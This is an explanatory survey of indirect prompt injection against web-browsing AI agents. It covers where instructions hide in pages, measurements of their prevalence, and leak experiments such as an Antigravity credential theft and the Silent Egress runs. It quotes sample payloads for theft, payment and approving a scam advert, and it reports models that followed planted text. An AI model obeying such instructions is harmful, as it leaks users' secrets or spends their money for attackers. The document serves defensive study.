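# Web content planted to manipulate AI agents

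## How an AI agent reads a web page

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions with tools, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages or paying for things. People use agents to compare products, sort email and collect information, and much of that work starts with pages that strangers wrote. Whoever writes such a page can try to steer what the agent does next. Site owners, sellers and job applicants already do this on live websites, and security researchers have studied it since 2023, mostly under the name indirect prompt injection.

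A language model on its own only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On each pass, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as a web address. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's context and runs the model again, until the task is finished or another stopping condition is met.

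A model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next output, regardless of who wrote it. The context includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools (which can also carry attacks) and the results of earlier steps. Willison notes that the record of earlier steps is the agent's short-term memory.

### From the server to the model

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle on a shopping site. The model writes a call to a page-reading tool, and the harness fetches the page and returns its content to the model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes this sequence for several browser agents. The page changes form more than once after the harness fetches it and before the model reads it.

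The server's response consists of headers followed by a body. The headers are lines of technical information, such as the file type and how long a browser may keep a copy. Browsers do not show them to people, and a site's operator can add extra headers containing any text. The body is usually HTML, which is the page's words wrapped in tags that mark elements such as headings, links and images. HTML can also hold comments, which programmers leave for one another, and metadata for search engines.

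A browser turns this raw page into the rendered page by applying style rules, written in CSS, that set each element's colour, size, position and visibility. It also runs any scripts, which can add or remove text after the page arrives. A person sees only the result.

An agent may receive a web page in any of several forms. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guide for web developers on web.dev, lists screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree, the outline of headings, buttons and labels that a browser builds for screen readers. Screenshots come closest to what a person sees, but they are slow to analyse and use many tokens, so the guide treats them as a fallback, according to Search Engine Journal. Many systems use a cruder method, a text extractor that strips out the tags and keeps the words.

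Whatever its format, the agent's observation of a page is added to the model's context with its other inputs. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the model receives, at every step, the user's task, the chat history, the list of open pages, the current address and its observation of the page. The model then gives an answer or makes another tool call, and the page's text helps determine which.

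### A page about bins

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test from September 2026 that shows how far a person's view of a page can differ from a model's. Saxton published an imitation council page about bin collections. It listed a price of £52 a year, £40 for a second bin, and two collection days, Tuesday for northern areas and Thursday for southern ones. The page also contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it, each in a different place. Together, the instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell the user that the subscription was free.

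The extractor kept the page's text nodes (the stretches of words between tags) and ignored the CSS, so it treated white text on a white background like any other text. It dropped the HTML comment and the image's alt text (a description for people who cannot see the image) because neither is a text node. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days.

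A different reading method would have let through a different set:

| Where the instruction sat | On screen (person or screenshot) | Extracted text | Raw HTML | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | no | no | yes | no |
| Block that the CSS hides | no | yes | yes | no |
| White text on white | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alt text of an image | no | no | yes | yes |
| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | no | yes | yes | no |
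| Visible note to AI assistants | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The extracted-text column records what happened in the test. The others follow from what each format normally keeps.

Saxton asked the question about bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the right price and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. A check afterwards found no new file, task, sent message or extra agent. Saxton does not rely on the result, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". The test covered only one page and one home-built system.

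The format in which a page reaches a model also affects whether the model follows instructions planted in the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) tested this with 100 different instructions found on real pages. The researchers gave 13 models each page in four formats (extracted text, HTML, the raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the rendered page) and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on extracted text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses. The researchers attribute the difference to tags, comments and styling, which show a model that a sentence was hidden but are removed when the text is extracted.

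The HTML and raw-response figures look better than they should because about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in errors, and a failed run cannot follow planted instructions. The errors occurred because the pages were too long for some of the models. Snapshots produced few errors, so they make a fairer comparison with extracted text, though part of the difference may come from hidden text missing from the snapshots. The test also covered only summaries, and the models had no tools to misuse.

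### No firm line between data and orders

Older software can keep commands and content apart. Many websites use databases that take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers broke into them by typing SQL into boxes meant for a name or a search term. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the typed text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run that text as a command.

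Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that operation distinguishes the developer's sentences from the web page's. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a line in the CV asking for approval. The recruiter considers that line data, but the model may act on it as an instruction.

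Developers try to add a boundary by marking where outside text begins and ends, and by training models to give the developer's and user's words priority over anything else that looks like an instruction. This helps, and the agents in the bin test did distinguish their instructions from outside text. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence as the text they enclose, and training makes the model more likely to follow that priority without guaranteeing it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

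A model sometimes follows a planted instruction even after recognising it. Khodayari and colleagues saw six runs in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then complied, for instance by switching to German.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that if an application fetches documents for its model, an attacker needs no access to the application and can leave text where it is likely to retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. When the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, most people assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues also showed the indirect attack working on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. The assistant could read the page open in the user's Edge browser, and instructions on that page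 changed its behaviour even when the user could not see them.

A planted instruction is text in a page or file that tells a machine reader what to do, written by someone other than the agent's user or developer. A machine reader is any automated system that reads pages with a language model, such as an agent, an AI search engine, a summariser or a tool that screens job applications.

Page text can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction if the model can't tell that text from trusted data. A harness often labels the buttons and links on a page so that the model can say which one to click. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports that page text disguised as this kind of trusted data could make three real agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where an attacker chose. A filter that looks only for commands could miss such text.

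### What makes web content adversarial

A page can also influence an agent's choice without giving it instructions, so a definition based on instructions alone would be too narrow. Web content is adversarial when its author aims it at a machine reader to change what that reader does, and the user would object if they knew.

An advertisement written for people fails the first condition because it isn't aimed at machines, even if it sways a model. An honest image description is partly for machines, but it fails the second condition because it only describes the image and isn't meant to change what the machine does. The third condition separates manipulation from help. Saxton found a supplier's technical documentation that contained an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. This instruction is meant to change what the machine does, but most users would welcome it.

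The definition covers a note, whether visible or hidden, if the user would object to the requested action, but not if the user would welcome it.

The third condition is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what a user would think of something they never saw. Only the user's view counts. Someone copying a site against its owner's wishes would object to a message that stopped the copying, so the message is adversarial in this sense, whether or not the owner has a right to post it.

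*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a trap as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that interacts with it, and sorts traps into six classes by what they target. *Content injection* traps target perception, with commands in comments, styling, metadata or media files that people do not notice. *Semantic manipulation* traps influence reasoning through slanted wording and framing, without an overt command. *Cognitive state* traps corrupt what an agent remembers or learns from, for example by slipping false documents into a collection that it consults. *Behavioural control* traps explicitly command the agent to drop safety rules, send out private data or start further agents that serve the attacker. *Systemic* traps target many agents at once, as when a false financial report sets off a wave of automated selling. *Human-in-the-loop*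 traps turn the agent against the person supervising it, perhaps by wearing down their attention until they approve anything. The paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes more theoretical than the rest. Franklin made a stronger claim in a post on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, writing that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The two claims are compatible, since a proof of concept may be a simulation, and the paper says that attacks on the human overseer remain largely unexplored.

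### Who can plant it

A site's operator has the most control, since they can change everything the server sends, including headers. Operators planted about four-fifths of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in a large public archive of web pages. Contributors, such as sellers who write their own product listings or employers who post jobs on someone else's platform, have less control. Commenters can write only in reviews, forums and replies, but an agent summarising reviews will read their text. The TRAP researchers built their tests on copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services because such sites let users write in many places. A calendar invitation can also put text in front of an agent.

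Hostile outsiders can reach an agent without having an account on the site that the user meant to visit. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who publish their own page and use search engine optimisation to get it retrieved, send an email that an assistant will process, or add text to a passage that the user copies and pastes into a chatbot. An outsider might also break into a site and alter its pages.

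Planted text sometimes targets the site that hosts it. For example, a critic of a shop could post a review on the shop's own site, worded so that AI shopping assistants warn shoppers away. Whether those shoppers would object probably depends on whether the warning is true.

A person reading that page can usually see that a reviewer wrote the complaint and the shop wrote the description. An extractor may merge the two under a single web address, so a user who trusts the shop cannot be sure that the agent is acting only on the shop's words.

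## Instructions planted in web pages

The definition of a planted instruction covers any wording, whether or not the instruction is harmful. It includes orders to abandon the task and delete files, as well as polite requests to cite the page. It also includes requests that fit the user's task so closely that an agent may carry them out as part of the job.

### The sixth quiz problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with such a request in a PDF instead of a web page. The PDF was an algebra quiz with five questions, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. A PDF can hold a layer of machine-readable text that differs from the printed page, and Howard made a second version of the quiz that changed only that layer. The additions included a question about which AI model was solving the quiz, a request for a cryptographic signature, a small instruction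 borrowed from *The Shining*, and a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation.

Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session each time, with the same request for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the five questions and the challenge in the plain version. With the altered version, they also solved the sixth problem, but neither visibly complied with the other hidden requests. Claude noted that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, but it still solved the problem. Howard ran each combination only once, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

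The sixth problem is hard to classify because it reads just like the five visible ones. All six are instructions to solve something, and the user wrote none of them. But the visible problems are written for students, and the user asked for answers to them. No student looking at the page could see the sixth, so in practice only software would act on it. That makes it a planted instruction, even though its wording doesn't refer to software.

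Whether the hidden request is also adversarial depends on the user. A teacher preparing an answer key might object to an extra answer that matches nothing on the page, or might not care. Howard is more concerned about who gets to define the assignment than about the algebra. The assistants apparently rejected the hidden requests that looked out of place and accepted the one that looked like more of the same work. An agent that pays the invoices in a folder or orders the items on a list could have the same difficulty if someone added an extra invoice or item.

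Planted instructions are not always adversarial. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes many attacks, so it opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it. The note is a planted instruction because it is openly addressed to machines and meant to change what they do, but it is not adversarial, since few users would object to it. A count of planted instructions can therefore include some that are not attacks.

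### Places of planting

The simplest place to plant instructions is in a page's visible text. Every kind of machine reader can pick them up there, including agents that work from screenshots, but the author relies on people overlooking the text or not caring about it. Unit 42 found one example in the footer of a site that impersonated a betting platform. The planted text recommended the site as the only trustworthy source.

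Styling can hide text from people while leaving it in the page. The author makes the text tiny, transparent or the same colour as the background, moves it off the screen, or covers it with another element. As the bin test showed, a text extractor passes this hidden text to the model with everything else. A script can also add the instruction after the page loads, so a scanner that reads only the original HTML won't detect it.

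HTML comments and metadata are also hidden from visitors. Social networks and messaging apps use metadata to build link previews, so an AI system that processes only the preview may still receive an instruction planted there.

Structured data is a block of facts about a page, such as a product's price and rating, in a format made for machines. Site owners add it for search engines. People never see it, but search systems are designed to read it.

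Response headers can carry an instruction as well, but it matters only if the agent's tools pass the headers to the model.

Site-level files describe a whole site to automated visitors. Examples are sitemaps, which list the site's pages, and llms.txt, which some owners write to guide language models. Crawlers routinely fetch sitemaps, so an instruction planted in one could reach systems that never open the pages people visit.

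### How researchers looked for them

Khodayari and colleagues started by searching 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. (A host is a server name, such as shop.example.com.) They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, which they built by collecting known examples and swapping in other verbs, targets and identities.

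Most matches in Common Crawl were other material, such as tutorials, documentation and news about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected representative pages and reviewed unresolved cases one by one. Of 27,860 candidates, they confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about 10 instances and 8 affected pages per million URLs. The instances appeared on only 285 hosts, roughly one in 87,000.

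They then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines by numerical address and so reach servers that no page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added results help to describe what planted instructions look like, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers retrieved only responses that already matched their phrases. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives a rate of 13 per million for the same study, which is about a quarter too high because it divides the combined total by the number of Common Crawl pages alone.

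*AI threats in the wild*, a Google study published in April 2026, also used Common Crawl. The researchers searched for common signatures of planted instructions, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place in its document, and then reviewed the results by hand. They repeated the search on several monthly editions of the crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. They published categories and examples but no totals.

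The security companies used different methods. Unit 42 described 12 cases from its own monitoring data and gave percentages for the wider collection, but no sample size. Forcepoint used trigger phrases to search public websites for live examples and published ten payloads in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) of Signals Corps searched the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition.

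Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Signals Corps sell security products, so they gain if readers find the threat alarming. Google builds AI agents and also sells security services. Khodayari and colleagues list no security company among their affiliations. The commercial interest matters most for Unit 42 and Forcepoint, because readers cannot check how they chose their cases. It matters less for Andrews, who gives the sample size and reports few attempts, most of them pranks.

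### Who plants them and where

Site operators planted four-fifths of the Common Crawl instances, and more than half of those were in response headers. Contributors to platforms, such as employers posting jobs, planted 17.6%, and only 1.8% came from comments and other user posts. The table shows where all 15,387 instances were, including those from Censys and Shodan.

| Place | Instances | Share |
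|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Ordinary page elements, visible or hidden by styling | 4,608 | 29.9% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% |

Site-level files on 13 sites held 284 of these instances. They are even rarer in llms.txt files. Signals Corps, where Andrews works, examined that file on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two.

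In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues checked whether the instructions in ordinary page elements were visible on screen. They found 236 visible and 2,703 hidden. Another 1,583 were no longer there, and the pages containing the remaining 86 would not load. The 236 visible instructions make up 1.5% of the whole collection. Unit 42, by contrast, classed 37.8% of its cases as visible plain text.

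Part of this gap comes from what each team collected. Headers, comments, metadata and structured data are always invisible on the page, and they make up 70% of the academic dataset, while none of Unit 42's delivery methods uses headers. Of the instructions in ordinary page elements that Khodayari and colleagues could still inspect, 8% are visible.

The definition of "hidden" probably explains some of the remaining difference. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. This includes white text on a white background, but also some grey text that most people can read. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which may include text that a visitor could scroll to. They found low contrast in 2,397 instances and text outside the window in 1,802, with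 many instances in both groups. The share that a person could notice is therefore probably above 8%, but there is no good way to tell how close it is to 38% without Unit 42's sample size.

The counts for headers appear to conflict even more. Khodayari and colleagues counted 7,887 instructions in headers, while Andrews counted 30 sites with injection attempts. One site can account for thousands of instructions, because a server that sends an extra header usually sends it with many pages. In the Common Crawl part of the academic study, which covered 1.2 billion URLs, only 179 hosts had instructions from their operators, whether in headers or elsewhere. Andrews's 30 sites in 217 million responses is a similar rate.

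The other header instances came from Censys and Shodan, and many of them seem to have a common origin. One instruction, to return a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the 2,042 in the combined dataset. Most of these must have come from Censys and Shodan, because Common Crawl yielded only 285 affected hosts in all. One header name occurred on 1,017 hosts, which suggests that a single operator or piece of software may be responsible for nearly all of these cases.

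The two teams also judged headers differently. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every header match as genuine without inspecting it, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use in headers. This is probably safe for phrases as specific as theirs, but it would not be for broader search terms. Andrews found AI-related keywords in the headers of 1,709 sites that were not addressing AI.

Most headers that address AI are harmless. Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent one, and 7,271 of them only pointed agents to another resource, usually an llms.txt file. Of the 30 sites with injection attempts, 22 sent pranks.

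### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted their instances by apparent aim. An instance can have more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the machine reader or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
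| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most disruptive instructions ask for useless output, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. Only 157 instances contained commands to do things such as delete a database. Protective texts forbid training on the page or reusing someone's biography. Owners who want to expose automated visitors typically ask any AI system to include a telltale phrase in its reply, which could reveal that a bot wrote a job application or a forum post.

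The researchers class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but their figures show that the two overlap heavily. The host counts in the first two rows add up to far more than the 2,042 hosts in the dataset, so at least 1,617 hosts appear in both. Most hosts had only one instruction, so on many sites the same text counts as both an attack and a defence. For example, a site owner who wants to keep scrapers away may ask for random numbers to make scraping useless.

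The attempts at data theft were few and mostly crude. Nine of the 13 were aimed at the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and four at secrets such as access keys. One instruction was to email out the model's prompt data and write a limerick about cheese. Google also found a small number of theft attempts, which were less sophisticated than its other examples. It did not see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

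The instructions are also repetitive. After removing variable parts such as names and numbers, Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instances into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of instances. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Some other templates come from only one or two site owners, who repeat them across many pages. A single host accounts for 541 of the 1,521 promotional instances, all of which declare its pages the authoritative source on their topic. Because a few owners can add so many instances, the host column is often a better guide to how many people use a given kind of instruction.

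Some instructions had a more specific target. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Advertising platforms screen submissions for scams, and the page's author evidently expected a language model to do the screening. The page contained 24 attempts to deliver the same message, using various kinds of concealment, encoding, other languages and text assembled by scripts, so that a filter that caught most of them might still miss one.

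Unit 42 calls this the first reported detection of a real instruction designed to get past AI advertisement review. It knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working review system. The page shows what a scammer tried and how much effort went into it, but not whether it worked.

Unit 42 reports that the most common aim in its wider collection was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). The figure for data destruction is far above the roughly 1% in the academic dataset, which may well be because a security company's monitoring finds more malicious sites than a general archive does. Unit 42 gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell what these percentages represent, or whether the 24 attempts on the advertisement page count as one case or as 24.

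Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a similar range in Forcepoint's ten payloads. One falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Another credited the page's content to a named consultant and encouraged readers to hire him. Others were meant to make agents delete files, obtain a secret access key or send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani argued that the payment instruction was intended for immediate use rather than as a probe, because it gave an exact amount, address and steps.

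That is a lot to infer from wording alone, and the example may not be new. A month earlier, Unit 42 had described a $5,000 PayPal instruction on two sites with similar names. Both companies also describe an instruction that leads agents to a donation page run through the payment company Stripe. The two reports may describe the same pages, so they should not count as independent evidence of how common payment fraud is.

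Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. According to Help Net Security, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation because people copy instructions from elsewhere, including articles about prompt injection.

### Whether they are spreading

Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 edition of Common Crawl than in the November 2025 edition. That would be fast growth if it continued, but Google published the percentage without the underlying counts. If malicious cases are as rare as the other studies suggest, a handful of sites could account for the rise. Changes in which pages Common Crawl visited could also contribute.

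*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Many planted instructions stay in place for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages archived at each point, 93% already contained a planted instruction three months before October 2025, 77% six months before and 66% a year before.

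These figures come from tracing the history of pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so they leave out instructions that owners had planted and removed earlier. In the later visibility check, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone by January 2026, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. Some may still have been there, because a site can show automated browsers a different page, although the researchers reloaded the pages by hand to check for this. Instructions that operators put into headers or site-wide templates probably last longer than those in individual listings.

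Planted instructions were less common among the 10,000 most visited domains, and rates rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Rates were high even among some popular job listing, web hosting and shopping sites. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

### Whether models follow them

In the 5,200-run summary test, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%), about 50 of them on extracted text. Results also varied with model size. The table groups the 13 models by number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training, and shows how often each group followed the instruction, failed with an error or pointed out the instruction.

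| Models | Runs | Followed it | Error | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source, size unpublished | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Small models reading extracted text followed planted instructions most often, at 8.0%, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups in the same format. Size does not fully explain the results, since large models followed more instructions than medium ones. But there were only three large models, with 14 successful attacks among them, so a single vulnerable model could account for that difference.

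The test's rates are hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. First, the researchers gave each of the 100 instructions the same weight, so a wording that appears on one page counts as much as one that appears on thousands. Second, extracted text leaves out response headers, and a random draw from this collection probably included some header instructions. If so, some of the extracted-text runs gave the model nothing to follow, and the 3.9% for that format understates how often models comply with an instruction that reaches them.

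The figures also mix instructions of very different quality. Most of the texts in the collection are jokes, protests or one-line orders that nobody adapted to a particular system. Nakibly and Babo tested a more selective set of 43 attacks from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. They replayed these attacks offline to five models standing in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Once the researchers stripped out the HTML comments that hid the attacks, no model complied.

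The user's request can matter as much as the planted text. In October 2026, Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by planting instructions in response headers. The models found the headers during everyday tasks such as checking whether a site was running, but by default they ignored the instructions. In nine runs, Andrews prompted them to follow the site's directions, and they complied in seven. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result resembles that of Howard's quiz. In both cases, the user had let outside text guide part of the work, by giving the model a quiz to solve or telling it to follow the site, and the models then accepted instructions from that text.

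### What the searches miss

Common Crawl does not log in to websites, so it contains little from the major social networks. Google notes that planted instructions also occur on social networks and has set them aside for a separate study. Ordinary users can write most freely on these sites, so the 1.8% share for user posts may be low partly because Common Crawl leaves out most of their content.

Common Crawl also skips sites whose owners have opted out of crawling. These probably include some of the owners most hostile to AI, so there may be many more protective texts than the thousands counted in the academic study.

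Cloaked pages, which show AI agents different content from what other visitors see, are harder to find. A site can serve Common Crawl a clean copy, and searches based on that archive would then miss the planted text. Some sites already detect AI bots for other purposes. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. This does not show that any of them serves different content to bots.

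The most general limitation of these searches is their reliance on familiar wording. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all started with known phrases, so they mainly found instructions that resemble known ones. In the academic dataset, 99% of instances tell the model to drop its current task, but this share cannot be generalized to all planted instructions because the search phrases largely selected for it. The searches would probably miss an instruction in an unfamiliar phrasing, in a language other than English or inside an image. They would probably also miss Howard's sixth problem, which is worded as ordinary algebra. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

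Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, tried a similar phrase search on a month of GitHub discussions. Automatic filtering left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing prompt injection. They then searched instead for hidden text, which GitHub does not display to people but an agent receives. They narrowed 4.9 million items with hidden text to 2,281 findings, or 16 per million of all items searched, using two rounds of classification by language models, a check for text copied from projects' own forms, and a manual review.

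Their rate looks higher than the open web's, but two-thirds of the findings are messages from software projects to their own agents. Those don't count as planted instructions here, because the people running the agents wrote them. Excluding them leaves 762 findings, about 5 per million.

The search for concealment misses instructions in plain view. It also depends on careful review. The language models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but when Nakibly and Babo examined each one, they confirmed only 32, along with 11 that the models had classed as something milder. An unchecked automated count could therefore overstate the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

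The 43 confirmed attacks differ sharply from the instructions researchers found on ordinary web pages. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access keys, compared with 13 of the 15,387 instances in the academic web study that attempted data theft. More than half of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project runs, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied how the project set it up. Coding agents on GitHub often hold credentials and can run commands, while many systems that read ordinary pages only summarise or index them. The open web may contain so few serious attempts at theft partly because, until recently, few of the systems reading it had access to anything worth stealing.

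## How planted text leads to leaks and payments

The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent can access and what actions it can take. If a summariser reads an instruction to email out its user's files but has no access to files or email, the worst it can produce is a bad summary. A leak has different requirements from a payment.

### Three conditions for a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal private data through an agent: access to that data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. This kind of theft, which security researchers call exfiltration, fails if any of the three is missing.

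A leak requires a way to send data out, and this condition is the easiest to overlook. A web address can contain data, and the server receives the whole address with each request. A tool that opens pages or loads images can therefore also send data out, and so can a link that the user clicks.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown such leaks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data leaked. That protects the product but doesn't make its model any harder to manipulate. It also doesn't help people who combine tools from several vendors, such as one that reads email, one that fetches web pages and one that posts messages, because no vendor is responsible for the combination.

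In 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a leak in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, summarises how it worked. An online guide to integrating a piece of software contained an instruction in one-pixel type. When the agent read the guide, its model, Gemini, followed the instruction and gathered credentials and code from the developer's workspace. It then used a second agent, which controls a browser, to open a web address that the attacker monitored, and that visit sent the data to the attacker.

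Removing any one of the three conditions would have stopped this attack. If the agent had worked only from documentation that the developer had already checked, the instruction would not have reached the model. If the workspace had held no credentials or private code, there would have been nothing to steal. Antigravity's browser already had a list of approved sites, but PromptArmor reported that the default list included a public service that records any web request sent to it, and the attack used that service to receive the data. Without that service on the list, this attack could not have sent out the data the agent gathered. Of the three changes, a stricter list would probably limit a coding agent's usefulness least, since the agent needs to read documentation and code.

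### The Silent Egress experiments

In *Silent Egress*, eBay researchers Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a leak happens when all three conditions hold. They built an agent that, like many chat assistants, automatically fetches a preview of any web address in the user's message, including the page's title and metadata.

The agent's task was always to summarise a web page. Its context contained an invented secret, and it had a tool for making web requests. Instructions planted in the page directed the agent to send the secret to the researchers' server. The researchers judged success by the server's records instead of the agent's answer.

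The experiment varied where the instruction sat, whether the address led to the page directly or through redirects, and whether the model was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. Splitting a secret can defeat a filter that checks each request separately. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The table shows how often the agent contacted the attacker's server, with direct and redirected runs combined.

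| Place of the instruction | Secret sent whole | Secret sent in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the page | 100% | 80.0% |
| Title | 100% | 86.7% |
| Link text | 100% | 76.7% |
| Metadata description | 96.7% | 65.0% |
| All places | 99.2% | 77.1% |

Overall, the agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, the answer the user would have seen gave no sign of it, so a safety test based only on answers would have missed nearly all the attacks. In another 120 runs, which used harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

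The contact rate includes any request that reached the server, whether or not it contained sensitive data. When the instruction asked for the whole secret, the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs, slightly below the contact rate. For split secrets, Lan and colleagues report that part of the secret appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs but among the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first, so at least one must be wrong. Splitting clearly made the attack less reliable, but it is hard to tell how much of a secret an attacker would have recovered.

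The researchers chose conditions that favour the attacker. They put the secret in plain view of the model, and the developer's instructions explained how to call tools but gave no security rules. They argue that larger models might do no better, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow planted ones well. But they tested no larger model, and the results below suggest that strong models often resist simple attacks. The 88% figure comes from a small, unprotected agent, so it is weak evidence of how often agents leak in ordinary use.

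In a smaller set of runs, the agent could contact only a list of approved domains. It still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the list blocked every attempt. With a warning in the developer's instructions, 20 of 30 attacks succeeded, and labels marking the page as untrusted stopped none. The attacker's server was not on the approved list, however, and Lan and colleagues note that real attackers may route data through legitimate sites.

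### A three-dollar licence

For an attacker to make an agent act, the agent must read the planted text, have the authority to pay, post, delete or run code, and be able to use that authority without someone stopping it. The agent doesn't need access to private data. The security researcher Johann Rehberger calls this sequence an "AI Kill Chain". In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison summarises it as an injected prompt, a confused deputy and a tool call that runs automatically.

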